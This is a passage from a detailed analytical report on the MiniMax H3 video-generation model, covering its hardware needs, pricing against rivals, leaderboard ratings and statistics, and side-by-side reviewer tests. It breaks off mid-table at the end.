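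The total is about 128 GB with one transformer and about 195 GB with both. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB.

One solution is to keep most of the model in the computer's main memory and copy layers to the graphics card as needed. vLLM has a setup for two RTX 5090s at full 768p, and one for two RTX 4090s that starts at 1,024 by 576 pixels. Both keep the weights at their original precision but need roughly 400 GB of main memory, far more than a typical gaming PC has.

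Storing each of H3's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the memory it needs, with some loss of accuracy. Storing precomputed AdaLN adjustments also replaces about 26 GB of weights with a 1.5 GB table. Willison (2026), in *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx*, ran an 8-bit version of H3 on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip.

BrokeAmerican reports in *how much better is the cloud version of h3* that a 15-second clip took 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090 at 0.6 megapixels, a little over half the pixels of a normal 768p frame. An RTX 3090 takes almost twice as long. BrokeAmerican doesn't list the settings, but probably used fewer passes or a compressed model. The more powerful RTX 5090 needed over 17 minutes for 5 seconds of standard H3 at full size.

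Sol-H3 cuts those 17 minutes to 40 seconds by splitting the work between two models. H3 makes a draft at 672 by 384 pixels in four passes. LTX-2.5, an open video model from Lightricks, then adds detail at 1,344 by 768 in three more passes. About a third of the 40 seconds goes to Qwen3-VL-32B, which encodes the prompt in half a second. Most of that time is spent loading it into the card's memory and removing it again.

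The DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer, has 128 GB of memory, enough to keep a compressed version of this system loaded. To save space, the system's second stage always uses the same general prompt for clean, detailed video. This makes it closer to ordinary upscaling than to H3-Regenerate-2K, because it can't use the user's prompt to recover a blurred slogan.

### What H3 costs

According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax's August price list charged $0.13 a second for 2K and $0.08 for 768p. Pika, which also sells access to H3, lists the same prices. fal charges separately for its own versions:

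| Price per second | 480p | 768p | 1080p | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | – | $0.08 | – | $0.13 |
| H3 Max on fal | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.16 | – |
| H3 Max Turbo on fal | $0.025 | $0.04 | $0.08 | – |

A 15-second clip from standard H3 costs $1.20 at 768p or $1.95 at 2K. H3 Max costs the same at 768p, but its 1080p output costs more than standard H3's 2K output.

MiniMax also sells regeneration separately. Atlas Cloud reports that it costs $0.05 per second of output plus $0.05 per second of source video. A 10-second clip costs $0.80 to generate at 768p and $1.00 to regenerate, for a total of $1.80, compared with $1.30 to generate it directly in 2K.

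Regeneration saves money when users make three or more drafts and enlarge only the best. Three 10-second drafts and one regeneration cost $3.40, while three direct 2K clips cost $3.90. With two drafts, the costs are equal. People who make the drafts on their own computers pay MiniMax $1.00 for the regeneration, plus the cost of the script if they use H3-Context-IR.

### Does H3 cost less than a third as much as its rivals?

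At launch, MiniMax said H3's price per second at 2K was less than a third of that of mainstream models. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed these prices on August 24:

| Model | Price per minute | H3's price as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | $7.80 | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash | $6.00 | 130% |
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | $9.07 | 86% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro, 1080p | $20.16 | 39% |
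| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | 33% |

Of the 28 other models with a listed price, ten are cheaper than H3 and only Veo 3.1 costs more than three times as much. MiniMax's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about price per second.

The comparison mixes resolutions. Artificial Analysis says its prices are for 1080p, but the $7.80 a minute it lists for H3 is exactly the 2K price, and its Seedance 2.0 entry is for 720p. A 2K frame has four times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so H3 costs about a fifth as much per pixel as Seedance 2.0. MiniMax may have been comparing H3 with rivals' more expensive high-resolution options, but it didn't identify the models or resolutions in its launch post.

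The claim holds up better against Seedance 2.5. In late August, fal charged $7.10 for 15 seconds of Seedance 2.5 video at 720p. H3's $1.95 is 27 percent of that, at a higher resolution. But Seedance 2.5 prices vary widely between sources. People in the industry told 黄 and 樊 that it costs about 50 percent more than Seedance 2.0. Based on Artificial Analysis's figure for Seedance 2.0, that would be about $13.60 a minute, and H3 would cost 57 percent as much.

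Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI* (2026) reports a much larger gap: 0.8 yuan a second for H3 and 10 yuan for Seedance 2.5. It doesn't give Seedance's resolution. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, 15 seconds of Seedance video would cost about $21, three times fal's price for 720p, so the claim that H3 costs a twelfth as much isn't a reliable guide to what buyers pay.

MiniMax also said that H3 at 768p costs less than half as much as mainstream models at 720p. fal's August prices for 15 seconds at 720p give a mixed result:

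| Model | Price for 15 seconds | H3's $1.20 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | $1.50 | 80% |
| Kling 3.0 Standard | $1.89 | 63% |
| FLUX 3 | $2.55 | 47% |
| Seedance 2.5 | $7.10 | 17% |

H3 is the cheapest of the five models, but it costs less than half as much as only two of them, FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.5. It costs 53 percent as much as Seedance 2.0 at Artificial Analysis's price.

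## Where H3 placed in rankings

Most rankings of video models come from people who watch two clips and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Arena, a website that compares many kinds of AI this way, collect these votes on a large scale. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, instead scores each model on a set of tasks. H3 did well on all three, but its rank depended on the date, the task and the scoring rules.

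### How votes become ratings

In a blind vote, two models get the same prompt, and the voter compares their clips without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's rules as of early December 2026. Voters switch between the two clips in a single player and have to play at least 8 seconds of each. For clips with sound, the company asks voters to wear headphones and adjusts the loudness so that no model wins by being louder. In the text-to-video test, about one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer. If a voter fails these checks, the company discards every vote from that session. The August votes may have followed somewhat different rules.

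The company then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every video model a strength, s. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. It can compare two models that have rarely met, because both have met many of the same opponents. The company converts the strengths to an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess:

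R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + c

Substituting this into the first formula gives the expected preference in terms of ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the gap between two ratings affects the result, so the constant c is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis sets it by fixing one model's rating at 1,000. A rating of 1,184 therefore means nothing by itself, and ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable.

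The table applies the formula to some of H3's gaps on the leaderboards discussed below.

| Gap in points | Expected votes | Where H3 had this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4 to 49.6 | Behind Gemini Omni Flash in text-to-video, August |
| 7 | 51 to 49 | Behind Seedance 2.0 in image-to-video, August 24 |
| 73 | 60 to 40 | Ahead of Grok Imagine Video 1.5, same board |
| 145 | 70 to 30 | Ahead of Vidu Q3 Turbo, same board |
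| 290 | 84 to 16 | Ahead of the next open model on Arena, early September |

A model with a 145-point lead still loses three votes in ten. Some of those losses come from differences in taste and some from luck, since any model produces better clips for some prompts than for others.

### Confidence intervals and ties

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so leaderboards publish it with a 95% confidence interval. The interval shows how far the rating could plausibly be from the value that unlimited voting would give.

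Confirming a small rating gap takes many votes. A 3-point gap changes the expected share of votes by only 0.43 percentage points. If two evenly matched models meet n times, the margin of error on that share is about 0.98/√n, so a site would need around 51,000 votes between those two models alone to distinguish the gap from a tie. H3's image-to-video rating on August 24 was based on 6,483 votes against all its opponents combined.

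Artificial Analysis also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model. When these ranges overlap, the models' order may be due to chance. The company says the ranges may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent. Votes from the same person, or on the same prompt, can lean the same way.

*AI Video Benchmarks Explained* advises readers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. But a 50-point gap means that about 57 percent of voters prefer the higher model, and several thousand votes can be enough to detect that preference quite reliably. Someone choosing a model may still decide that the advantage is too small to matter.

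### H3 on Artificial Analysis in August

At launch, H3 placed first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video in the company's rankings, The Decoder reported. It was the first open model to lead any of them.

H3 had a rating of 1,130 for editing video with sound, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). Lower-rated models included Gemini Omni Flash and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 and HappyHorse-1.0.

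Differences between the tests may explain why H3 ranked first here but preserved source videos poorly in the test by Cong and colleagues. The tasks in that test involved a second video, while Artificial Analysis gives the model only one source clip and a written instruction. Artificial Analysis voters also judge each edit as a whole, so an attractive clip can win even if it preserves the original poorly.

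The company invideo, which sells video tools, lists H3's August rating for text-to-video with sound as 1,242, compared with 1,245 for Gemini Omni Flash and 1,225 for Seedance 2.0. H3 and Gemini Omni Flash were nearly tied. At these ratings, voters would prefer H3 to Seedance 2.0 about 52 times in 100.

The result was more striking as a gain for open models. In June, before H3 came out, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* at 1,211. The best open model, LTX-2.3 Fast from Lightricks, had 976. With a 235-point gap, voters would choose either leader over LTX-2.3 Fast about four times in five.

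The fullest August figures are for image-to-video with sound. On August 24, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible places | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1,191 | 1,184–1,198 | 1–2 | 15,007 |
| H3 | 1,184 | 1,175–1,193 | 1–3 | 6,483 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,182 | 1,174–1,190 | 2–3 | 9,647 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,103–1,119 | 4–5 | 5,840 |

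H3's interval overlaps with those of both neighbours, and it could place anywhere from first to third. The gap between third and fourth place is much larger than the margins of error, so the top three models are clearly ahead of the rest. The next open model, MAGI-2 Preview from Sand.ai, was 84 points behind H3.

H3 had moved from third place to second since launch without improving its rating. An online comparison with Kling and Seedance also puts H3 at 1,184 on August 1, with Seedance 2.0 at 1,196. Another copy of the leaderboard, from about August 24, has H3 at 1,185 and Seedance 2.0 at 1,192. When scores are this close, a few days of voting can change the rankings.

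Artificial Analysis ranks clips without sound on a separate leaderboard. Gemini Omni Flash led its image-to-video ranking with a rating of 1,365, followed by H3 with 1,346 and Seedance 2.0 with 1,337. H3 was second both with and without sound, so its picture quality evidently won votes even without good sound. The silent ratings look higher only because the two leaderboards use separate scales.

H3 lost its lead in editing within weeks. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* quotes an August leaderboard with Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in first place, at 1,189 plus or minus 7, from 5,225 votes. If H3 was still at its launch rating of 1,130, voters would have preferred Wan 3.0's edits to H3's about 58 percent of the time. This estimate is approximate because adding a strong model can shift the other ratings. Atlas Cloud sells access to Wan 3.0 and was discounting it at the time, but the figures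 come from Artificial Analysis.

### From October to December

Seedance 2.5 wasn't on the August 24 image-to-video board. It had joined by late October, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* showed seven models close together at the top:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible places | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 (768p) | 1,140 | 1,124–1,156 | 1–6 | 4,209 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | 1,123–1,153 | 1–6 | 5,054 |
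| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 1,121–1,155 | 1–7 | 3,688 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 1,115–1,149 | 1–7 | 3,368 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 1,111–1,143 | 1–7 | 5,144 |
| H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108–1,142 | 1–7 | 3,476 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103–1,139 | 2–7 | 2,799 |
| FLUX 3 | 1,086 | 1,070–1,102 | 8 | 4,170 |

H3 ranked first, but six of the top seven models could plausibly have done so. The expected split between H3 and the seventh-place model is only about 53 to 47. Three months after its release, H3 is best described as one of a group of equally popular models. It cost about a seventh of Seedance 2.5's listed price.

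H3's lead over Kling 3.0 grew from 112 points in August to 140 in October, while Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 hardly changed, from 119 to 121. H3's ratings of 1,184 in August and 1,140 in October can't be compared directly, because the model fixed at 1,000 was Seedance 1.5 pro in August and the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 in October.

The August and October rankings don't show that H3 improved. The August page describes its ratings as based on user votes, whereas the October page says that only evaluators the company had checked could vote on clips with sound. The H3 entry probably changed too. Its August price matched MiniMax's price for 2K, while the October entry is explicitly for 768p. If voters had mainly liked H3 for its high resolution, the 768p version should have done worse.

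H3 Max, fal's faster version, was rated 15 points below standard H3. That gap corresponds to a 52 to 48 split in votes, well within the margin of error. The ratings give no clear evidence that voters preferred the results of fal's extra training, or that they disliked the effects of whatever changes made the model so much faster.

Without sound, Gemini Omni Flash still led with 1,368. H3 scored 1,356, the highest of any open model and 81 points ahead of the next, a version of Cosmos3.

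In mid-November, an open model was still among the top three in a ranking by the news site MarkTechPost that used Artificial Analysis's ratings. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises the ranking but doesn't name the model. H3 is the most likely candidate because it led other open models in October.

By early December, Artificial Analysis had replaced its text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards with version 2.1. The new image-to-video test with sound has 1,000 prompts covering ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as physics, lip-sync and readable text. The editing test now uses 217 source clips and no longer includes tasks that extend a scene. H3's October rating may not hold on these tests, because the new prompts could favour different models.

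### H3 on Arena

Arena is separate from Artificial Analysis, whose own voting site is called the Video Arena. H3's first text-to-video score on Arena was 1,455, which tied it for third place. Daily News' *MiniMax-H3 Ties for Third in Text-to-Video Arena Benchmark* adds that H3 was three points behind Meta's Muse Video and 283 points ahead of the next open model. Another Daily News item identifies that model as Tencent's Hunyuan-Video-1.5.

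By early September, Arena's own leaderboard ranked H3 eighth, with a plausible range of sixth to ninth. Its score was 1,462 ± 10, from 7,648 votes. The score had risen slightly, but H3's rank had fallen, mainly because strong newcomers had entered above it. Alibaba's third-place model, for example, was new enough to have only 1,167 votes. It was almost certainly Wan 3.0, which entered the video board in the top three that week, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

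The leading model, from Google, was 53 points ahead of H3, which would give it about 58 percent of the votes in a direct comparison. A second Google model was 49 points ahead. It had almost 22,000 votes, so it had probably been on the site for months and may well have been Gemini Omni Flash. If so, the gap between it and H3 was much larger than on Artificial Analysis, where it was only 3 points in August. The two sites use different voters and prompts, which could explain the difference without either ranking being wrong.

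On Arena, H3 was far ahead of other open models. The next highest, from the Kandinsky team, scored 1,172, so voters would choose H3 over it about 84% of the time. H3 also scored 257 points higher than MiniMax's best earlier model, which corresponds to winning four votes in five. That gap is much larger than any between H3 and its closest current rivals.

钛媒体's *MiniMax H3 登顶开源社区第一* (2026) reported on August 5 that H3 ranked first in the world for image-to-video on Arena. The report came within a week of the launch, when a new model's score can still change quickly.

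In the week of November 9 to 15, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh on Arena's video board and Wan 3.0 was eighth, according to IT之家. In September, Wan 3.0 had been 32 points ahead of H3. If H3 was still behind Wan 3.0 in mid-November, it was ninth or lower.

### SuperCLUE's image-to-video test

SuperCLUE updated its image-to-video ranking on October 23, about the same time as the late-October board from Artificial Analysis. It has two parts, one for basic abilities and one for applied tasks. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) gives these totals:

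| Model | Total | Basic | Applied | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 71.46 | 67.10 | 75.82 | 1 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 67.38 | – | – | Reference only |
| Wan 3.0 | 66.63 | 68.51 | 64.75 | 2 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 65.79 | – | – | Reference only |
| Seedance 2.5 | 64.63 | – | – | 3 (tied) |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 64.06 | – | – | 3 (tied) |

The official ranking includes only Chinese models, with foreign ones shown for comparison. Models within one point of each other share a place. H3 leads by well over one point, and its total is also higher than those of the two foreign models.

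For H3 and Wan 3.0, the total score is the average of the scores for basic abilities and applied tasks. Wan 3.0 scored 1.41 points higher on basic abilities, but H3 scored 11.07 points higher on applied tasks. H3's overall lead therefore comes entirely from applied tasks, where it had the highest score of any model listed.

SuperCLUE gave a model zero for a task when a restriction, such as a ban on showing real people, a maximum clip length or a content filter, stopped it from producing a result. This complicates the comparison between H3 and both Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, which ran into such restrictions, as did PixVerse V6.

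A few zeros can change the order. Suppose every task counts equally and a model averages q on the tasks it completes, while failing to produce anything for a share f of them. Its total is then

total = (1 − f) · q

For Seedance 2.5 to have equalled H3's 71.46 on the tasks it completed, f would have to be

1 − 64.63 / 71.46 ≈ 0.096

So if restrictions blocked about one in ten of Seedance 2.5's tasks, its completed clips matched H3's average score. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's completed clips would match it if under 6 percent of its tasks were blocked. 快科技 doesn't report how many tasks either model missed, so the scores don't show which model makes better clips.

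The votes on Artificial Analysis suggest that the zeros had a substantial effect. H3 and Seedance 2.5 were 2 points apart there, an expected vote split of 50.3% to 49.7%. Voters can compare clips only when both models have produced one. In its current editing test, Artificial Analysis also leaves out prompts that a model declines and adds a note to the model's entry.

Scoring refused tasks as zero suits an advertising agency that films actors, since it may find a model useless if it refuses pictures of real people. Someone who makes cartoons may never meet that restriction and would learn more from a score based only on completed clips. However, leaving out refused tasks can inflate a model's score if those are the tasks it would have found hardest.

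快科技 doesn't name Wan 3.0 among the models affected by restrictions, though it gives those names only as examples. Comparing H3 with Wan 3.0 is therefore probably a better guide to quality than comparing it with Seedance 2.5.

### What the rankings leave out

Artificial Analysis asks each model for a 10-second widescreen clip. Its ratings therefore don't measure whether H3 can keep a face or a room consistent for its full 15 seconds, and they don't reflect Seedance 2.5's ability to make 30-second clips. A buyer who needs a continuous 30-second shot can't use H3, however close the two models' ratings are.

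The leaderboard tests also use simple inputs, either a written prompt alone or a prompt with one starting picture or one clip to edit. They don't measure how well H3 combines several reference files, so Li and colleagues' test is more informative for such work.

A vote between two clips doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Suppose half of one model's clips are usable, and four-fifths of another's. A user would need two attempts on average to get a usable clip from the first model and 1.25 from the second, which affects cost and patience. Ratings may reflect some of this difference, since unusable clips tend to lose votes. But if both models fail on the same prompt, the voter still has to choose a winner.

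People who make several versions and keep the best may prefer a model that is uneven but occasionally excellent to one that is reliably decent. A rating based on single clips can't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

Artificial Analysis scales anything above 1080p down to 1080p, which removes 44 percent of the pixels in a 2K widescreen frame, so voters under the current rules can't see all the detail in H3's 2K clips. It never enlarges smaller clips, and a 768p frame has only half as many pixels as a 1080p one. That makes H3's position in the October table impressive, but buyers can't use it to judge whether 2K output is worth the higher price.

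The overall rating also averages over very different tasks, so a model can lead overall and still be a poor choice for product labels if its lettering is weak. Under the current rules, the company publishes separate results for a use or ability once that category has enough votes.

The ratings may not apply to the downloadable version of H3, which doesn't include H3-Context-IR or H3-Regenerate-2K. Artificial Analysis turns on prompt rewriting when a model's developer recommends it, so voters probably saw clips based on scripts from H3-Context-IR. The August entry probably used H3-Regenerate-2K too.

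## What reviewers found in side-by-side tests

Unlike a vote between two clips, a reviewer's test can show which instructions each model missed, though reviewers cover far fewer prompts. The most detailed early comparison is 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3 VS Seedance2.5* (2026), published on August 1 and written by Huang Xiaoyi (黄小艺) of Silicon Star, a Chinese technology publication. H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had both launched on July 31. Huang gave both models the same long prompts and reference files for three tasks, then tried two more prompts, each on only one model.

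Huang used Seedance 2.5 at 720p through Xiaoyunque, ByteDance's video-making agent, and H3 through a different service with a different output size. Huang therefore warns against attributing every difference in sharpness to the models. An agent may also rewrite a prompt or divide it into shots before the video model starts, so Xiaoyunque could have affected more than sharpness.

### The museum film

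The first prompt was for a 15-second fantasy film set in a natural history museum at midnight. A fox walks in, finds a Tyrannosaurus skeleton waking up and touches it with its nose. The film had to have no cuts and follow five camera movements with exact start and end times. In one, the camera has three seconds to drop to about 20 centimetres above the floor and run alongside the fox.

| The prompt | H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
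|---|---|---|
| The camera dives through a hanging whale skeleton | No dive | The camera passes through a skeleton |
| It follows the running fox from the side | It follows from behind, and the fox never really runs | It moves to the fox's side, and the fox runs |
| The film is a single take | Single take | Separate shots |
| The museum stays the same | Stable throughout | The shots look like different places, and pillars vanish at the end |
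| Skeletons fill the last view | The whale has become a whole animal | Several skeletons have become living animals |

In this film, H3 better met the requirements that applied to the whole clip, while Seedance 2.5 better met those that applied to a few seconds. Huang concludes that H3 prioritizes a film's overall look and that Seedance follows the director's instructions more exactly, but Seedance broke one explicit instruction, the ban on cuts.

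The agent may explain part of the difference. If Xiaoyunque generated the five sections separately and joined them, each would follow its own instructions, and the museum could easily change from one to the next. Huang doesn't say whether it worked that way.

### The advertisement and the robot

The second task was an advertisement for two canned drinks in which a dancer steps out of the printed design on a can, sets off a stage show and returns to the can. H3's version looked more like a finished commercial. The sweep of light over the can, the bubbles, the opening sound and the drumbeats matched the rhythm of the picture, and the closing slogan was correct and clear.

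In H3's video, the dancer never clearly performed the moonwalk in the prompt, and the blue ripples under the dancer's feet were missing. When the dancer returned to the can, the solid figure and the printed one mistakenly appeared together for a moment. The camera then ended on the left can instead of the one on the right.

Seedance's lighting was less polished, and its dancer took a few small running steps instead of moonwalking. But Seedance handled the change from a flat figure to a solid one better and finished on the correct can. Huang again declared no winner. An advertiser launching the product in the right-hand can could not use H3's last shot, however good it looked.

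Both models failed the third task, a training video for a two-armed robot. The prompt divides the screen into four views, one from the robot's head, one from each wrist and one from above the table. The right gripper has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left gripper, which puts it in a tray. Each contact must appear in all four views within two frames, or a twelfth of a second at H3's frame rate.

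In a test that called for one action seen from four fixed cameras at once, H3 showed the same viewpoint four times. Seedance produced different viewpoints, but its robot and movements had little to do with the prompt. A higher resolution wouldn't have fixed either failure. Films rarely use this setup, so both models probably had few examples to learn from.

### Fifteen seconds or thirty

The museum and robot films were 15 seconds long, H3's maximum, so they couldn't test Seedance 2.5's ability to generate 30 seconds at once. Seedance 2.5 also accepts up to 50 pictures, videos and sound clips per request, compared with 12 for H3, according to the September article by Huang and Fan (黄 and 樊). Wan 3.0 also generates 30-second clips, in 1080p with sound, and accepts documents and web pages as input.

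The extra time matters most for an unbroken shot or a long dialogue. With H3, the user would have to join two clips and might see or hear the join.

Producers of short dramas, a large market for AI video in China, divide their stories into many standard shots. 黄 and 樊 report that these producers find it hard to justify Seedance 2.5's higher price. Someone also has to organise the 50 reference files and write instructions, which can run to over a thousand characters, on who does what, in which order, and how the camera moves.

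No reviewer seems to have compared a 30-second Seedance clip with two joined H3 clips of the same scene. Such a test would show how much quality H3 users lose at the join, and whether Seedance keeps people and places consistent for all 30 seconds. In Huang's museum film, Seedance failed to keep them consistent for even 15 seconds, although the agent may have caused this.

### Titles, lettering and graphics

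Several reviewers praised H3's lettering and graphics. On launch day, the Chinese reviewer Digital Life Kazik (数字生命卡兹克) rated H3 above Seedance 2.0 for titles, moving posters and graphics, but below it for high-tension film shots.

锦缎's *试用了H3之后，我们确信MiniMax这回要好起来了* (2026), also from launch day, says H3 keeps text more consistent than Seedance 2.0, but gives no prompts or scores for the comparison. The writers used H3 to make a comic-book-style title sequence for a British mystery, with a popular song, and say it worked on the first attempt. They also gave H3 pictures of an old Beijing alley and of a person holding a phone, which it turned into a scene from the photographer's point of view. They describe the scene's depth, colour and detail as perfect. Much of the article argues that MiniMax deserves a higher valuation, so these judgements need support from more neutral tests.

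Huang's advertisement offers some support, since H3 got the slogan right despite making several mistakes elsewhere in the clip. But Huang doesn't report that Seedance 2.5 got its slogan wrong, so the test doesn't show that H3 has an advantage over the newer Seedance model.

The praise is compatible with Runware's warning about small text and exact logos because the two concern different sizes of lettering. In a title 200 pixels high, each letter is about six tokens tall. The letters on a bottle in the background might be 20 pixels high, less than one token. A model can therefore produce excellent title sequences and still misspell a label. Runware was also describing edits, in which H3 has to reproduce existing lettering exactly, whereas a new title only has to be legible and correctly spelled.

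H3 also did well at adding graphics to real footage. *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes a test in which the creator @hasantoxr used H3 to add hand-drawn glowing lines to a filmed scene. The creator described the lines' path in words, and H3 matched the lines to the light in the scene. An artist would normally do this in a program such as Adobe After Effects. Leiphone adds that H3's importance to the industry depends on whether it can reliably repeat such results in real work.

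The same article compares H3 with Seedance on a stage trick. Two magicians wave their wands, smoke rises, and when it clears their suits have changed colour, to white for the man on the left and black for the man on the right. Their gloves have to stay the same. The curtain behind them then changes from dark red to dark blue. 雷峰网 prefers H3 and says its success rate was very high, but doesn't give the number of attempts for either model.

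The trick requires H3 to change the right details and leave others alone, which is a good fit for a model that keeps scenes consistent. H3 has to simulate little physics because the smoke hides the moment when the suits change.

### Landscapes, buildings and distant faces

智东西 tested H3 on its own on August 3. The first prompt was for a 15-second aerial film of a mountain landscape. The snowy peaks and grassland looked real, the light and camera movement were natural, and the long shot stayed coherent. However, a temple in the landscape looked artificial. Viewers may notice errors more easily in a building than in a mountainside, because a bent roofline or a missing column stands out.

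The second clip was an advertisement for a milk tea linked to a video game. H3 told the story clearly over six shots and kept the style consistent, but it showed the shop assistant handing over the drink twice in a row. The clip could last at most 15 seconds, so the shots averaged no more than 2.5 seconds each, and the repeated action wasted a noticeable part of the advertisement. As in Huang's tests, H3 handled the look of the clip better than the arrangement of its actions.

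LabMike3D, who ran H3 through the program ComfyUI, reports in *Why MiniMax H3 Ruins Faces on Wide Shots?* that faces look fine in close and medium shots, but that H3 badly distorts them in wide shots, even at 720p. Another user replies that faces get worse as they take up less of the frame. This fits the size of H3's tokens, since a face 64 pixels high is only two tokens tall.

LabMike3D suggests making quick drafts at low resolution and enlarging them with another model. The other user prefers to check the prompt in a small draft, then generate the clip again at a higher resolution. The enlarging model has to work from the damaged face in the draft. Generating the clip again starts from different random noise, so the composition may change.

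In *Minimax H3 prompt adherence really varies depending on the resolution*, a user who ran the official model on four B300 chips reports that how well H3 follows a prompt depends heavily on the output size. Small drafts may therefore be a poor test of a prompt, and comparisons that use small clips to save time could understate how well H3 follows prompts at its normal size.

### The broken pot

In September, 雷峰网 published a much less favourable comparison by Wu Haiming (吴海明), who had also written its launch-day article. In *给 AI 一张陶罐碎片图，它能还原破裂过程吗？* (2026), Wu tested whether H3 could work backwards from a result to the events that caused it. Wu supplied a picture of a broken clay pot from the Japanese cartoon *Detective Conan* and a written storyboard in which a cat enters a pottery studio through a high window and knocks the pot off its stand.

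Wu first looked at H3's clip on its own. The clip begins with the whole pot in the studio. The cat comes in and approaches, the stand shakes, and the pot tips, falls and breaks. The last shot shows large curved pieces with pale edges, much like those in the picture. H3 left out the picture's subtitles and watermark, as the prompt specified. The moment when the cat touches the pot wasn't entirely convincing, but the story was clear.

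Wu then gave the same picture and storyboard to Seedance 2.0 Fast, a speed-oriented version of ByteDance's older model. Each model made its clip in a single attempt. Seedance took 3 minutes 23 seconds to make 10 seconds of video on ByteDance's servers. H3 took 54 minutes 4 seconds, 16 times as long, to make a similar clip on Wu's own server, which had one Nvidia RTX A6000. Wu attributes much of the difference to the older graphics card and unoptimised software.

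雷峰网 judged Seedance's clip better in several ways:

- **Contact:** Seedance showed how the cat knocked the pot over. In H3's clip, it was unclear whether the cat touched the pot at all.
- **Fall:** Seedance's pot seemed to have weight, and its pieces slid and came to rest. H3 showed that the pot broke without showing much of how.
- **Realism:** Seedance came closer to the live-action look in the prompt, while H3's clip still looked partly animated.
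- **Sound:** The noises at the start of H3's clip didn't sound like a cat's paws or claws on a window frame.
- **Ending:** H3 left out the cat's escape through the window.

Seedance's clip had a fault as well. Its cat seemed to push the pot over on purpose, without the randomness of a real animal.

The complaint about realism may reflect the reference picture more than H3's ability to make realistic video. The picture came from a cartoon. Wu praises H3 for preserving its muted cartoon style in the first part of the article, but criticises a similar look in the comparison because the prompt called for live action. H3 also kept too much of a reference's look in Atlas Cloud's test with the ramen cook. A photograph of a broken pot would have made the comparison fairer.

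The versions tested could also have affected the results. Wu doesn't mention using H3-Context-IR, though the storyboard serves part of the same purpose. Wu may also have run a compressed model, with some loss of quality, because an RTX A6000 has only 48 GB of memory. However, Seedance was running in its faster version.

Chance is harder to rule out. Suppose both models show the contact clearly in half of their attempts. If each makes one clip, the probability that one succeeds and the other fails is

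2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

So a test with one attempt each would find a difference half the time, even though the models were equally good.

H3's weakness with physics does appear in other reviews, however. Leadde, a company that sells video tools, reports that Curious Refuge, an online school for AI filmmakers, found Seedance more reliable in action scenes that depend on physics. H3 sometimes introduced visual errors or unconvincing movements. Leadde's account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of clips, but the finding agrees with Wu's test and with Kazik's view of high-tension shots. Agreement among three reviewers with different tasks is stronger evidence than a single test with a broken pot.

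In Wu's two articles, H3 beat Seedance when smoke hid the change and lost when the viewer had to see one object strike another, so the results don't contradict each other. The hosted service may also have helped H3 in the first test, if Wu used it.

### Tests by sellers and the number of attempts

Same-prompt tests in English come mostly from companies that sell access to the models. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 vs Seedance 2.5 vs MiniMax H3* shows the three models' clips for ten prompts, stacked in one frame, and leaves viewers to judge the results. The collection is useful because it includes failures: Atlas Cloud didn't adjust the prompts for any model or regenerate clips to get a better result. Identical prompts can still favour one model, since H3 responds best to scripts in its own format.

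fal's *Seedance 2.5 vs. MiniMax H3* uses four prompts, each designed to expose a different weakness. The first shows a rescue swimmer in the open door of a helicopter above a rough sea, with the camera position and sounds specified for each few seconds. It combines two of H3's apparent weaknesses, dense timed instructions and physical action. fal sells both models, but it also develops its own version of H3, so it isn't a neutral judge.

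PixVerse's *MiniMax H3 vs. Seedance 2.0* has a more serious problem because it uses MiniMax's official examples. MiniMax had an incentive to publish its best clips, while the Seedance 2.0 clips weren't selected in a similar way. Seedance generated its clips at 720p from the same prompts, and the three pairs were a title sequence, an advertisement for glasses and a film about a chair. PixVerse, which makes competing video models, acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like test.

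Selection can have a large effect. If a model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one good clip in four attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ ≈ 0.87

A reader who sees only the best of the four would think the model was more than twice as reliable as it is. The articles vary in how much they reveal about this:

| Test | Prompts | Comparison | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
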